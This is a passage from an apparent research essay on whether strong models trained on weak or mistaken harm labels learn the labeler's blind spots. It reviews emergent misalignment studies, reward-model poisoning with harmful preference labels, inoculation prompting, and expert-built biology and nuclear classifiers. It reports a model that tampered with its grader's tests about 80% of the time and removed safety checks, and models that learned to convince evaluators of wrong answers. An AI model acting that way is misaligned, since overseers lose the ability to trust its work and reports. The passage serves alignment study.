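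The evidence for this is only correlational. The instructed and immersive answers also differ enough in wording for a simple word-counting program to tell them apart, so belief may not be the only cause. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only Qwen and Gemma models, with one fine-tuning method.

Their results also seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, in which subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

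If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any of their false-fact datasets, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, though both flagged most of the answers in datasets of openly harmful advice. A permissive label on a request that looks like homework would be just as hard to notice.

### When the model learns to judge

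All these models learned to give bad answers, whereas a student in the weak-to-strong setup learns to judge requests. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) come closer to that setup by training reward models, which judge answers instead of writing them.

Researchers fine-tuned two existing reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful answer labeled as better in every pair. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. One answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the other says a doctor should see the child that day. The first answer is calm and reassuring, so a layperson could easily prefer it.

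Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in the team's tests. Afterward, it did so in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from the seven subjects it hadn't trained on. The effect varied by subject. After medical training, the model preferred harmful advice in every test pair about home safety, but in only 55% of those about relationships.

Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on pairs of sound medical answers, with labels that preferred the politer one. This model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, so the harmful labels caused most of the effect. But politeness training reduced the average score gap between sound and harmful answers from about 37 points to 3. Evidently, narrow training of any kind can greatly shrink a reward model's safety margin, which wrong labels could then reverse.

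Ordinary language models changed less when trained on the same data. The Llama model that the reward model was built on favored harmful answers in 24.8% of pairs before this training and in 54% to 71% afterward, depending on the training method and subject. A model that learns to score answers may therefore be more vulnerable than one that learns to write them.

But the harmful labels did not reverse the reward models' judgment of every kind of harm. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, accuracy fell from 96.3% to between 85% and 90%. Puri and Prakash infer that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm, perhaps one for bad advice that sounds plausible. They did not train a chatbot with the altered reward models, so it is unknown how far the damage would spread.

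Wang and colleagues studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned programming from a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests of its code. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. The same model almost never cheated when a stricter grader supervised it.

The cheating model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task. Wang and colleagues warn that weak supervision of stronger models could have similar effects. Their result suggests that a labeler's blind spot may lead to related kinds of dishonesty in the student without making it broadly misaligned.

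### Why occasional honest mistakes may do less damage

In most of these experiments, all the training examples were bad, but a competent labeler produces few bad ones. In the example with 10,000 requests, only 3.55% of the labels wrongly pass a harmful request.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment became visible at 25% with subtly wrong health advice and at 75% with insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, although the tests found no misalignment at that level. The 3.55% in the example is close to 5%, but the bad answers in this study were intentional, and a more active feature does not show that honest labeling errors cause misbehavior. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversations and half was bad advice. Five of the six resulting models showed negligible misalignment,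 and the sixth misbehaved about 18% of the time.

The effect of bad examples depends on which ones are used as well as on their share of the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a bad dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. A labeler's mistakes are not a random sample of harmful requests, so an average result for mixed data might not apply to them.

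Correct labels on evident harms would also limit how far carelessness can spread. If a student in the example gave *every* harmful request a 10% chance of being harmful, its average loss in the expert-only slice would be 0.07 nats lower than with a confident override. But its loss on the evident harms would rise by about 0.34 nats, almost five times as much, because the labeler flags 95% of those.

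These labels offer less protection in subjects missing from the training data. A student that learned to pass dangerous chemistry requests might also pass dangerous requests about medical devices if the labeler had never judged any on that subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model misbehaved most on prompts that it represented as similar to its bad training data. They reject the explanation that the model takes on a new persona. On their account, wider damage from permissive labels should appear first in requests that resemble the mislabeled ones.

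A model may also learn something different from honest mistakes than from deliberate ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on naturally occurring human errors, including vulnerable code from public software projects and poor answers to math questions. Some of the models became both incoherent and misaligned, but so did models trained on good human answers. The models that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and their toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data that is more clearly malicious.

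A student could likewise attribute a permissive label to the labeler's ignorance. It would then learn that the labeler doesn't know this compound, and would have no reason to conclude that harm is acceptable. If the student copies the label, that still leads to suppression, but it would stay narrow.

Researchers also need a control before they can attribute any wider damage to the permissive labels. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training too, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) counts only the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code. The equivalent control for permissive errors would be a student trained on the same requests with correct labels.

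### Preventing or reversing the spread

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Correct labels on ordinary requests might therefore stop a student's general carelessness while leaving the student just as permissive about restricted compounds.

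*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports on three sizes of a model trained on wrong trivia and bad code. The results suggest that larger models may be more susceptible to the resulting harm. Further training on good data partly or fully reversed the harm in almost every case.

*Inoculation prompting* tries to prevent the spread. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," before a request paired with insecure code. Since the instruction already makes the bad answer more likely, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. The developer leaves out the instruction when people use the model. The educational framing in Betley and colleagues' control may have worked much the same way.

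Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on insecure code in this way showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary instructions. The bad behavior was still easy to bring back by telling the model that it was evil, and even an instruction that only mentioned writing secure code had some effect.

Another paper from the same year, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested whether a model could learn one trait from its training data without another. The data rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When instructed to be brief during training, the model became almost as playful as it would have without the instruction, but learned almost none of the brevity. The method worked best when the instruction produced the unwanted trait before training. That can be hard to arrange, since a model may refuse to misbehave. In *Inoculation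 Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment from the original models.

For permissive labels, a developer could add "Judge this request as someone with no scientific training would" during training and remove the instruction afterward. The student would ideally attribute the mistakes to the instruction and keep its own judgment for normal use. This seems more promising than asking a model to be evil, because the model has little reason to refuse to imitate a layperson. The developer can also add the instruction to every request, so they don't need to know which labels are wrong. But the student has to learn what counts as harmful from the same labels whose mistakes it should ignore, whereas playfulness and brevity are separate traits.

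Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether inoculation works when the misalignment comes from false information. They also cite research by Dubiński and colleagues on *conditional misalignment*, in which a model behaves well on general tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Inoculation, dilution with good data and later training on harmless examples could all hide misalignment in this way. A student might then pass every general safety test and still approve requests that use a compound's trade name.

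## The case that experts must supply the missing judgments

Confidence losses, brief training and inoculation prompts leave the wrong labels in place and are meant to limit what the student learns from them. A developer could instead pay someone who recognizes the harm to correct the labels, or to write the rules that the labeler follows. The case for doing so holds even if students don't copy every mistake, because nobody can reliably predict when they will, and some of the harms are too serious to leave to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on experts in this way for harms involving biological and nuclear weapons.

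### The line between help and harm is partly a policy

Suppose a student model knows as much virology as any specialist, and training has suppressed none of that knowledge. A vaccine researcher asks it for detailed help with modifying a virus. The model can judge what that help would make possible, but it can't work out from virology alone whether its developer wants to allow such help.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives one developer's answer, for a chatbot that can also browse the web and run programs. These are its main categories for biology. The last column refers to an access program that OpenAI was then building for vetted customers.

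| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponization | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully advance work on self-replicating biological agents | No detailed, practical help | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews | General answers | General answers |

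The vaccine request falls in the middle category, which explicitly includes beneficial research. An ordinary user won't get detailed help with it, but a vetted laboratory could, even though the biology is identical. A student that overrides permissive labels only when it expects someone to get hurt might allow the ordinary user's request, which would be wrong under this policy.

Another developer could reasonably draw the line between harmful and harmless requests elsewhere, which would change the "correct" labels used to train the strong ceiling. But this argument applies mainly to requests near the line. Most policies would give the same label to a request for a tightly regulated compound hidden behind a trade name, and a student that recognizes the name has nearly all the information it needs to label the request correctly.

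### How OpenAI's experts defined biological harm

OpenAI wrote its categories with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and had a wider group of experts review the work. Together they described the stages of a possible attack and looked for *critical* steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop an attacker or cause a long delay, several types of attacker would have to take it, and AI could play a central part in completing it.

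These conditions concern attackers and their difficulties as much as biology. An ordinary-looking laboratory question may deserve caution because attackers tend to get stuck on the step it concerns. A model trained on thousands of biology papers could answer the question without having learned that attackers get stuck there.

The experts supply the definitions but don't have to judge every conversation, because a strong model does most of the recognizing. A fast classifier first picks out the conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides which category an answer belongs to. For each model, OpenAI reports *recall*, the share of relevant items it catches, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are right.

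| Model | Task | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast classifier | Find conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Find weaponization and high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Biology experts labeled the reasoning model's test items by hand and calibrated their labels against one another. The items were deliberately difficult, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so the model should do better on ordinary traffic. OpenAI also chose to accept more false alarms to catch more dangerous conversations.

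These figures aren't enough to calculate the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the model flags, because that also depends on how many of the test items were harmless. The reasoning model flagged about 46% of the harmless items if half of the test items were harmless, and about 11% if four-fifths were.

A written definition therefore doesn't convey everything known by the experts who wrote it. In the *SciHazard* study, strong models almost always agreed with experts when a fixed table of regulated materials settled the question. Distinguishing between two kinds of dual-use biology takes more judgment, and even a reasoning model with a detailed taxonomy missed a sixth of the dangerous items in this test.

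Experts also helped to find the gaps. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous answers out of the chatbot and sent OpenAI 179 sets of conversations. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI dealt with some of these by changing the product or its filters. On review, it decided that its policy allowed the others, so a specialist's concern didn't settle whether an answer was permissible.

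For harms outside the natural sciences, Anthropic works with specialists in areas such as radicalization, child safety and mental health. They test its models with difficult prompts, and their findings shape its policies, training and detection systems. A mental-health specialist might well notice the harm if a chatbot kept advising lonely people to let their friendships lapse.

### A classifier built on restricted knowledge

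Unlike biologists, who publish much of what they know, governments classify a good deal of their knowledge about nuclear weapons. A language model and its developers probably haven't read the classified part. When recognizing a danger depends on such facts, the request belongs in the "neither" cell of the four-cell table, where no training method will produce an override.

Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. By late 2024, NNSA staff were testing whether people could misuse Claude for nuclear weapons work. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the company kept the findings private because the subject was sensitive. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two organizations had built a classifier together.

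1. After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA provided, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
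4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

The artificial prompts were useful because the NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations.

In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Its only errors were worrying prompts it missed, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the test used 300 of them, about 81 were harmless.

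Eighty-one harmless conversations are a small sample on which to base a false-alarm rate of zero. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of flagging none of them. A 1% rate would matter in practice because real attempts to get help with a weapon are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics are worrying. The classifier would catch about 95 of those and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

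The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous test prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic describes the classifier's performance on real traffic as good, but the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

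The test measured how well the classifier applies the NNSA's list, because both the classifier and the prompts came from the NNSA's guidance. A danger missing from the list would probably be missing from the test too. Anthropic also did not report a comparison with a classifier trained on laypeople's labels. The project therefore shows that a developer can use expert judgments without having the expertise, but it does not show how much a strong model would have recognized without the list.

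It also made Anthropic dependent on a government agency. In early 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge sided with Anthropic in August on the broader restrictions, but an appeals court in September let the Pentagon keep excluding the company. A classifier can keep running without the agency that wrote its indicators, but a developer without clearance would find it hard to update them.

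### A few expert labels among many weak ones

If an expert label costs far more than a weak one, a developer has to decide how many of each to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best mixture in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. Their weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters, and their student, Llama 3 8B, was 16 times as large. They priced a correct label at an imaginary $1 and a weak label at 10 cents. The student trained on the weak labels first and then on correct labels for other examples.

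These are the best average results on three sets of questions about everyday situations:

| Budget | Student's accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only weak labels, because a handful of correct ones can't teach the student much. With a lot of money, only correct labels were worth buying. A mixture worked best in between. At $257, about half the money went on weak labels, which taught the student the task roughly, and the other half went on correct labels, which refined what it had learned.

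More capable student models needed fewer correct labels. On a general knowledge exam, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts, although Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier training may have made this exam especially easy. If the trend holds for harm judgments, experts may need to label fewer items as models improve.

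The experiments used a small model's scattered mistakes on ordinary questions, which pose a different problem from a labeler's blind spot. If an expert relabels 500 of the 10,000 requests in the example, chosen at random, only about 15 will be expert-only harms. The weak labeler will still have wrongly passed more than 250 others, and the student has to learn from those 15 examples to disregard those labels. Training on the expert labels last should help, but Mallen and Belrose did not test it on mistakes of this kind.

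Choosing the 500 requests deliberately would be better. Mallen and Belrose tried one method, *uncertainty sampling*, which sends the expert the items whose predicted probability is closest to 50% after the student has trained on the weak labels. At a budget of $257, accuracy was 79% with this method and 77% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The method could fail badly for expert-only harms. A student that has learned to copy the labeler gives requests with these harms a 10% chance of being harmful, which is too far from 50% for them to be sent to the expert.

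A developer could instead have the student label the requests *before* training and send the expert those where its label differs from the weak one. This should find many of the restricted compounds if the untrained student recognizes them when prompted. An expert could also write down what to look for, such as regulated materials and their trade names, and a simple search would then find most of the relevant requests.

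Money spent on expert labels should go into training data rather than prompt examples. Mallen and Belrose also put two labeled examples into every prompt, which raised accuracy by up to five points at the same budget. The correctness of those two labels made little difference, but the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal.

### Helping the labeler judge

The other way to save experts' time is to make the labeler better. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the argument about the two reporters, proposed an experiment called *sandwiching* to test methods for doing this. It uses a model that is sandwiched between two groups of people, because it knows more about a subject than laypeople do but is less reliable than experts. The laypeople try to get good results from the model with whatever assistance the researchers want to test. Experts take part only at the end,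 when they judge how well the laypeople did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any single doctor has read. The question is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. In the paper's own, simpler experiment, people answered difficult questions with help from a language model they could not simply trust. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this experiment a first proof of concept for sandwiching.

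Later researchers have tried other kinds of assistance. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which deliberately disadvantaged judges made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. A user who can't fully specify or check a program guides a model in writing the program's requirements, and success is measured by how close the result comes to what an expert's supervision would achieve.

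For a request about a restricted compound, the labeler could simply ask the strong model what the unfamiliar name refers to and whether any law regulates it, then check the official list. This puts the model's knowledge into the label before training, so there is no permissive error for it to learn. Similarly, web searches and a checklist brought GPT-4o-mini's scores much closer to the experts' in the *SciHazard* study.

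Manipulative text is harder, because there is no official list to check the assistant against. Naming the tactics did reduce their effect on people in Smith and colleagues' trial. But a labeler who can't tell friendly advice from manipulation may also be unable to tell whether the assistant's explanation of the text is sound, and research on human feedback has found that models can learn to convince evaluators of wrong answers. If the assistant is the same model that wrote the text, it may also have a reason to defend what it wrote.

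Sandwiching still needs experts to judge the results, but it changes what they spend their time on. A few hundred expert judgments might correct only a small part of a large training set, but they can show how often assisted labelers still miss a harm. Estimating that rate takes only a sample of the harms, whereas correcting the labels directly requires someone to find them all.

### When experts disagree, fall behind or don't know

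The *SciHazard* graders needed well over an hour per item and still agreed only moderately on overall harm, so critics can fairly ask whose judgment the expert labels would express. But they agreed much more closely on narrower questions, such as whether a plan would work. A developer can put those questions to experts and decide separately how much risk to accept. Training a model on laypeople's labels wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because the model would then accept a level of risk that nobody had discussed.

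Experts' lists also go out of date. The NNSA's indicators evidently didn't prepare the classifier for a surge of news about nuclear weapons. OpenAI expects to revise its threat model as politics, AI and biology change, for example if governments regulate commercial laboratories differently. It also pays outside researchers to report ways around its safeguards, and it can patch its filters, update its policy or retrain the model when someone finds one. These repairs can be quick, but only after a person notices the problem. A student that understood *why* the listed items are dangerous might recognize a new one as soon as it appeared, which is the main advantage optimists claim for generalization.

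Secrecy makes this worse for nuclear weapons. The NNSA could share only indicators below a certain classification level, so the classifier can't include any that were too sensitive to share. The same is true to a lesser degree in biology, where OpenAI leaves details out of its public account because attackers might use them. Smaller developers then have to find their own experts or do without. Anthropic has offered to share its approach with other companies, which would help, but they would still need access to the indicators.

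The objection most likely to be decisive concerns harms that no expert has described. A future model might discover that two harmless products are dangerous together, or find a way to influence people that psychologists have never studied. No expert could have listed such harms in advance, and the experts who check the results at the end of a sandwiching experiment wouldn't know to look for them.

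Experts may be able to confirm a danger that they wouldn't have discovered themselves. If a model explains why the two products are dangerous together, a chemist can check the explanation or test it safely in a laboratory. But the model has to point out the danger first, and training on permissive labels may have taught it not to. If experts can't check the explanation, they can't supply the label or the test, and the developer has to rely on how the model generalizes.

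## Whether the labeler's mistakes are easier to learn than harm itself

A student can fit weak labels in two ways. It can learn what "harmful" means and treat the labeler's mistakes as noise, or it can learn what this labeler flags, mistakes included. Copying the labeler gives a slightly lower training loss, but students don't always find the rule that fits best, especially in a short training run. The dispute between optimists and pessimists therefore depends partly on two testable questions: whether the student can predict where the labeler errs, and which concept it learns when several fit the labels.

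When labels are yes or no, a student model that can produce the right answers can copy every label by predicting where the labeler is wrong and reversing its own answer there. If it can't predict the mistakes, it can't determine which answers to reverse.

### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

In an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to judge answers from those numbers alone.

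Each labeler was a probe that could use only the first part of the list of numbers. Each student was a probe that could use more of the list, so it could reproduce its labeler exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The labelers trained on 10,000 questions and then labeled another 13,000 for the students.

The students barely improved on their labelers. They agreed with their labelers far more often than the labelers were right, so they had learned many of the labelers' mistakes. Even here, agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training included a light penalty on large weights.

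Next, the team flipped enough of the correct labels at random to match the labelers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

A third version combined the two kinds of error. The team took the labels from a probe that used 300 numbers and flipped some of them at random. The student was about as accurate as the probe had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A human labeler's mistakes are probably a similar mixture of slips and blind spots, and a student may well correct the slips but keep the blind spots.

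Fine-tuning changes the whole model, not just a probe, but Burns and colleagues found that the two methods gave broadly similar weak-to-strong results on language tasks. A bigger limitation is that the labeler and student shared the same activations, which makes the labeler as easy to copy as possible. A person or a small model would not share the student's activations.

### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

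In a second experiment, on the ordinary language tasks, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each dataset. Each set had exactly as many errors as a real weak model's labels, but on different examples. The right-hand column gives what a student would plausibly have to notice to predict those errors.

| Which labels are wrong | What would give them away |
| --- | --- |
| Those that the weak model really gets wrong | What a small model finds hard |
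| A random selection | Nothing |
| Those on the longest questions | Length |
| Those on the shortest questions | Length |
| Those on questions where the strong ceiling is least confident | The student's own doubt |
| Those on questions that the strong ceiling gets right most confidently | The student's own certainty |

The students' results differed greatly between the six, but a developer who checked only label accuracy could not have told the six apart.

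The type of error also affected the course of training. Students trained on labels containing the weak model's real mistakes often generalized well at first and then began to learn the mistakes. This happened much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because there was no pattern of mistakes to learn.

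The last row of the table comes closest to expert-only harms, since the labels are wrong exactly where the strong model is most confident of the answer. But flipping labels produces errors in both directions, while a layperson's mistakes on expert-only harms all go from "harmful" to "permissible". Errors in one direction are probably easier to learn, because the strong model can answer "permissible" whenever a request looks specialized, without having to work out the right answer and reverse it.

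If the kind of error matters this much, accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a labeler. Li and Cai show this for a linear student that learns from several labelers at once. The usual way of combining labelers gives very little weight to one who makes large errors. But if the student can't represent those errors, it filters them out and should give that labeler a lot of weight.

A developer might have to choose between a careful layperson who labels 94% of requests correctly but misses every trade name, and a hasty chemist who mislabels a random 10% of requests. The chemist is less accurate but probably the better teacher. To find out which labeler suits the student better, the developer needs some correct labels. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed depends on how many labelers the developer compares, not on how complex the student is, so a modest number may be enough.

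### When the student can see the label

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which they added the weak labeler's verdict to every question, in words such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then copy the verdict without learning anything about the labeler's weaknesses.

| | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
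| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Ordinary fine-tuning recovered essentially nothing. The confidence loss, which rewards the student model for being confident in its own predictions, still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is so uncertain (±0.108) that it could be zero.

A student that is good at predicting laypeople's opinions can come close to supplying the labeler's verdict on its own, even though no real dataset includes that verdict next to the request. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency.

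### How much students copy real labelers

In the main experiments, students usually agreed with the labeler more often than the labeler was right. If a labeler is right on 60% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the two must share mistakes on at least 15%. The student would have got some of those wrong anyway, but Burns and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that students imitate some of the labeler's errors.

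Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did, even though the team hadn't stopped training early. The trend also held when the team measured the probability a student gave to the wrong label, not just its final answer.

One explanation for why larger students copy fewer of a small model's mistakes is that they are bad at predicting them. Another is that they already know more of the right answers, which training on wrong labels has to override. The difference matters for harms that only experts recognize. A model that knows more chemistry should also resist a layperson's mistakes if its knowledge is what protects it, but the protection could disappear once people do the labeling if it depends on small models' errors being hard to predict.

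The team also added random noise to the labels to make them harder to imitate. The students copied the labeler less, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues have a filter for weak labels that predicts small models' mistakes well, which is evidence that the mistakes follow a pattern. They measure the filter by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter would score 1. Their filter scored 0.92 on general knowledge, 0.91 on chess puzzles and about 0.84 on math problems.

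However, the filter uses the labeler's activations, while a student gets only the question and the label. A small model's activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. The mistakes could then be predictable in principle but still hard for the student to copy, which would fit what Burns and colleagues found.

When students begin copying the labeler's mistakes is perhaps the most direct evidence of whether those mistakes are easier to learn than the task itself. Students only slightly stronger than their labeler typically improved throughout training, but much stronger ones often peaked early and then got worse. The task was evidently easier for those stronger students to learn than the mistakes, which they picked up later. When the labeler's errors were on the longest questions, the mistakes were so easy to learn that this delay was much shorter.

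Stopping training early can keep the student from learning some of the labeler's mistakes, and a developer can get a little of this benefit without any correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about five points, compared with 15 for stopping at the best possible time. On the preference task, even stopping at the best possible time raised PGR by only about five points.

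### Unfamiliar names and friendly advice

None of these experiments used labels for harm, so applying them to expert-only harms is a matter of inference.

A layperson's mistakes about restricted compounds look easy to predict, because a language model can easily tell whether a text sounds alarming. Harmless specialist requests make the mistakes even easier to learn. When a chemistry student asks about an ordinary solvent by its technical name, the labeler correctly marks the request "permissible", but this label and the labeler's wrong ones fit the rule "technical names are fine" equally well.

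But the right answer may be just as easy to learn for a student that already knows the compounds. It might flag them early in training and start to pass them later, as with the longest questions.

It is harder to predict which manipulative replies a labeler will miss. One labeler may notice flattery that another misses, and the same person may be more alert in the morning than after 200 conversations. These mistakes look more like random errors, which student models correct well, but only if the labeler is right more often than not.

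Suppose a student can recognize 100 replies as manipulative and learns how often the labeler flags such replies. The table shows how many the student would then flag.

| Replies the labeler misses | Pattern of the misses | Replies the student flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 100 | All are about friendships, and the labeler catches the rest | 60 |
| 40 of 100 | Random | 100 |
| 90 of 100 | Random | 0 |

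In the second row, the student learns that a manipulative reply has a 60% chance of being flagged, so it flags them all. In the third, it learns that the chance is 10%, so it flags none, even though it can't predict which ones the labeler will flag. For manipulation, then, the number of misses may matter more than their pattern. A labeling guide that raised the labeler's catch rate from 40% to 60% could greatly change what the student flags, while one that raised it from 10% to 30% might change nothing.

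A researcher could not tell which of these had happened from a student's overall agreement with its labeler. In the example with 10,000 requests, a student that copies the labeler only in the expert-only slice agrees with it on 96.4% to 97.1% of all requests. A student that overrides the labeler in the slice and copies it everywhere else can agree on 97.45%. The student with the dangerous blind spot therefore looks slightly more independent of the labeler. To detect the blind spot, the researcher has to measure agreement on the slice alone.

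### Which concept the student picks up

Even labels without mistakes could fit more than one concept. Labels on evident harms, for instance, fit both "dangerous" and "sounds dangerous". Which concept the student learns depends on how salient each one is.

In theory, a strong model could learn harmlessness from a labeler who misses some harms. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a simple nonlinear model in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its labeler and gets the hard ones, which the labeler can't capture, from its own pretraining. An optimist hopes that harmlessness can be learned the same way, with the layperson teaching the student what counts as harm and the student supplying the knowledge of chemistry.

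Experiments on what language models pick up are less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to get a model's own judgment without labels for the task. Some use no labels. One of these appends "true" and then "false" to each statement and looks for a pattern in the activations that clearly separates the two. Other methods use correct labels from a much easier task. Since no labels push the model toward a particular answer, these methods show which concept is most salient to it.

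The first test used math problems with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong. The team added a sentence in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of the solutions, chosen at random. The professor's answer was therefore useless as evidence, but adding it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra exclamation points and question marks to one solution changed accuracy by five points or less for most methods. Changing the tense changed it by two points or less for most methods.

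In other tests, two concepts competed within the same texts, and the prompt stated which one to judge.

| Texts | The prompt asks about | What most methods tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political statements | Political leaning | Political leaning |
| Political statements | Factual correctness | Political leaning |
| News comments | Toxicity | Toxicity |
| News comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, at least as much |

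When the prompt asked whether a political statement was correct, every method mainly tracked the statement's politics except one type, which combines many probes. When it asked about sexual explicitness, the only exception was a method that puts the model's own earlier answers into the prompt as examples.

So even a clear instruction may not direct a model to the right concept if another one is more salient. For example, a student told to look for manipulation could miss a warm reply that steers people away from their friends if hostility is more salient to the student. This is a guess by analogy, because Canavan and colleagues did not test manipulation.

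Salience is also hard to use as an explanation. Canavan and colleagues judge the professor's opinion to be more salient than the tense of a solution because it did more damage, so salience can't independently explain the damage. Burns and colleagues list defining salience well as an open problem. One measure that doesn't depend on the outcome of training is how well a model does a task from a prompt alone. By this measure, concepts become more salient as models grow. On seven language tasks, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest it often worked about as well as fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues ran the tests in the table on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so a stronger student might do better.

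### When nearly all the examples are safe

Dangerous requests are rare, so a developer's unlabeled data may contain hardly any. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences only did a legitimate administrative task, while others also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The methods had to rank the malicious sequences above the safe ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples scored an AUROC above 0.75. The one method that did better used correct labels from the unrelated task of judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Another method reached 0.75 with the smaller model when half of the training examples were malicious.

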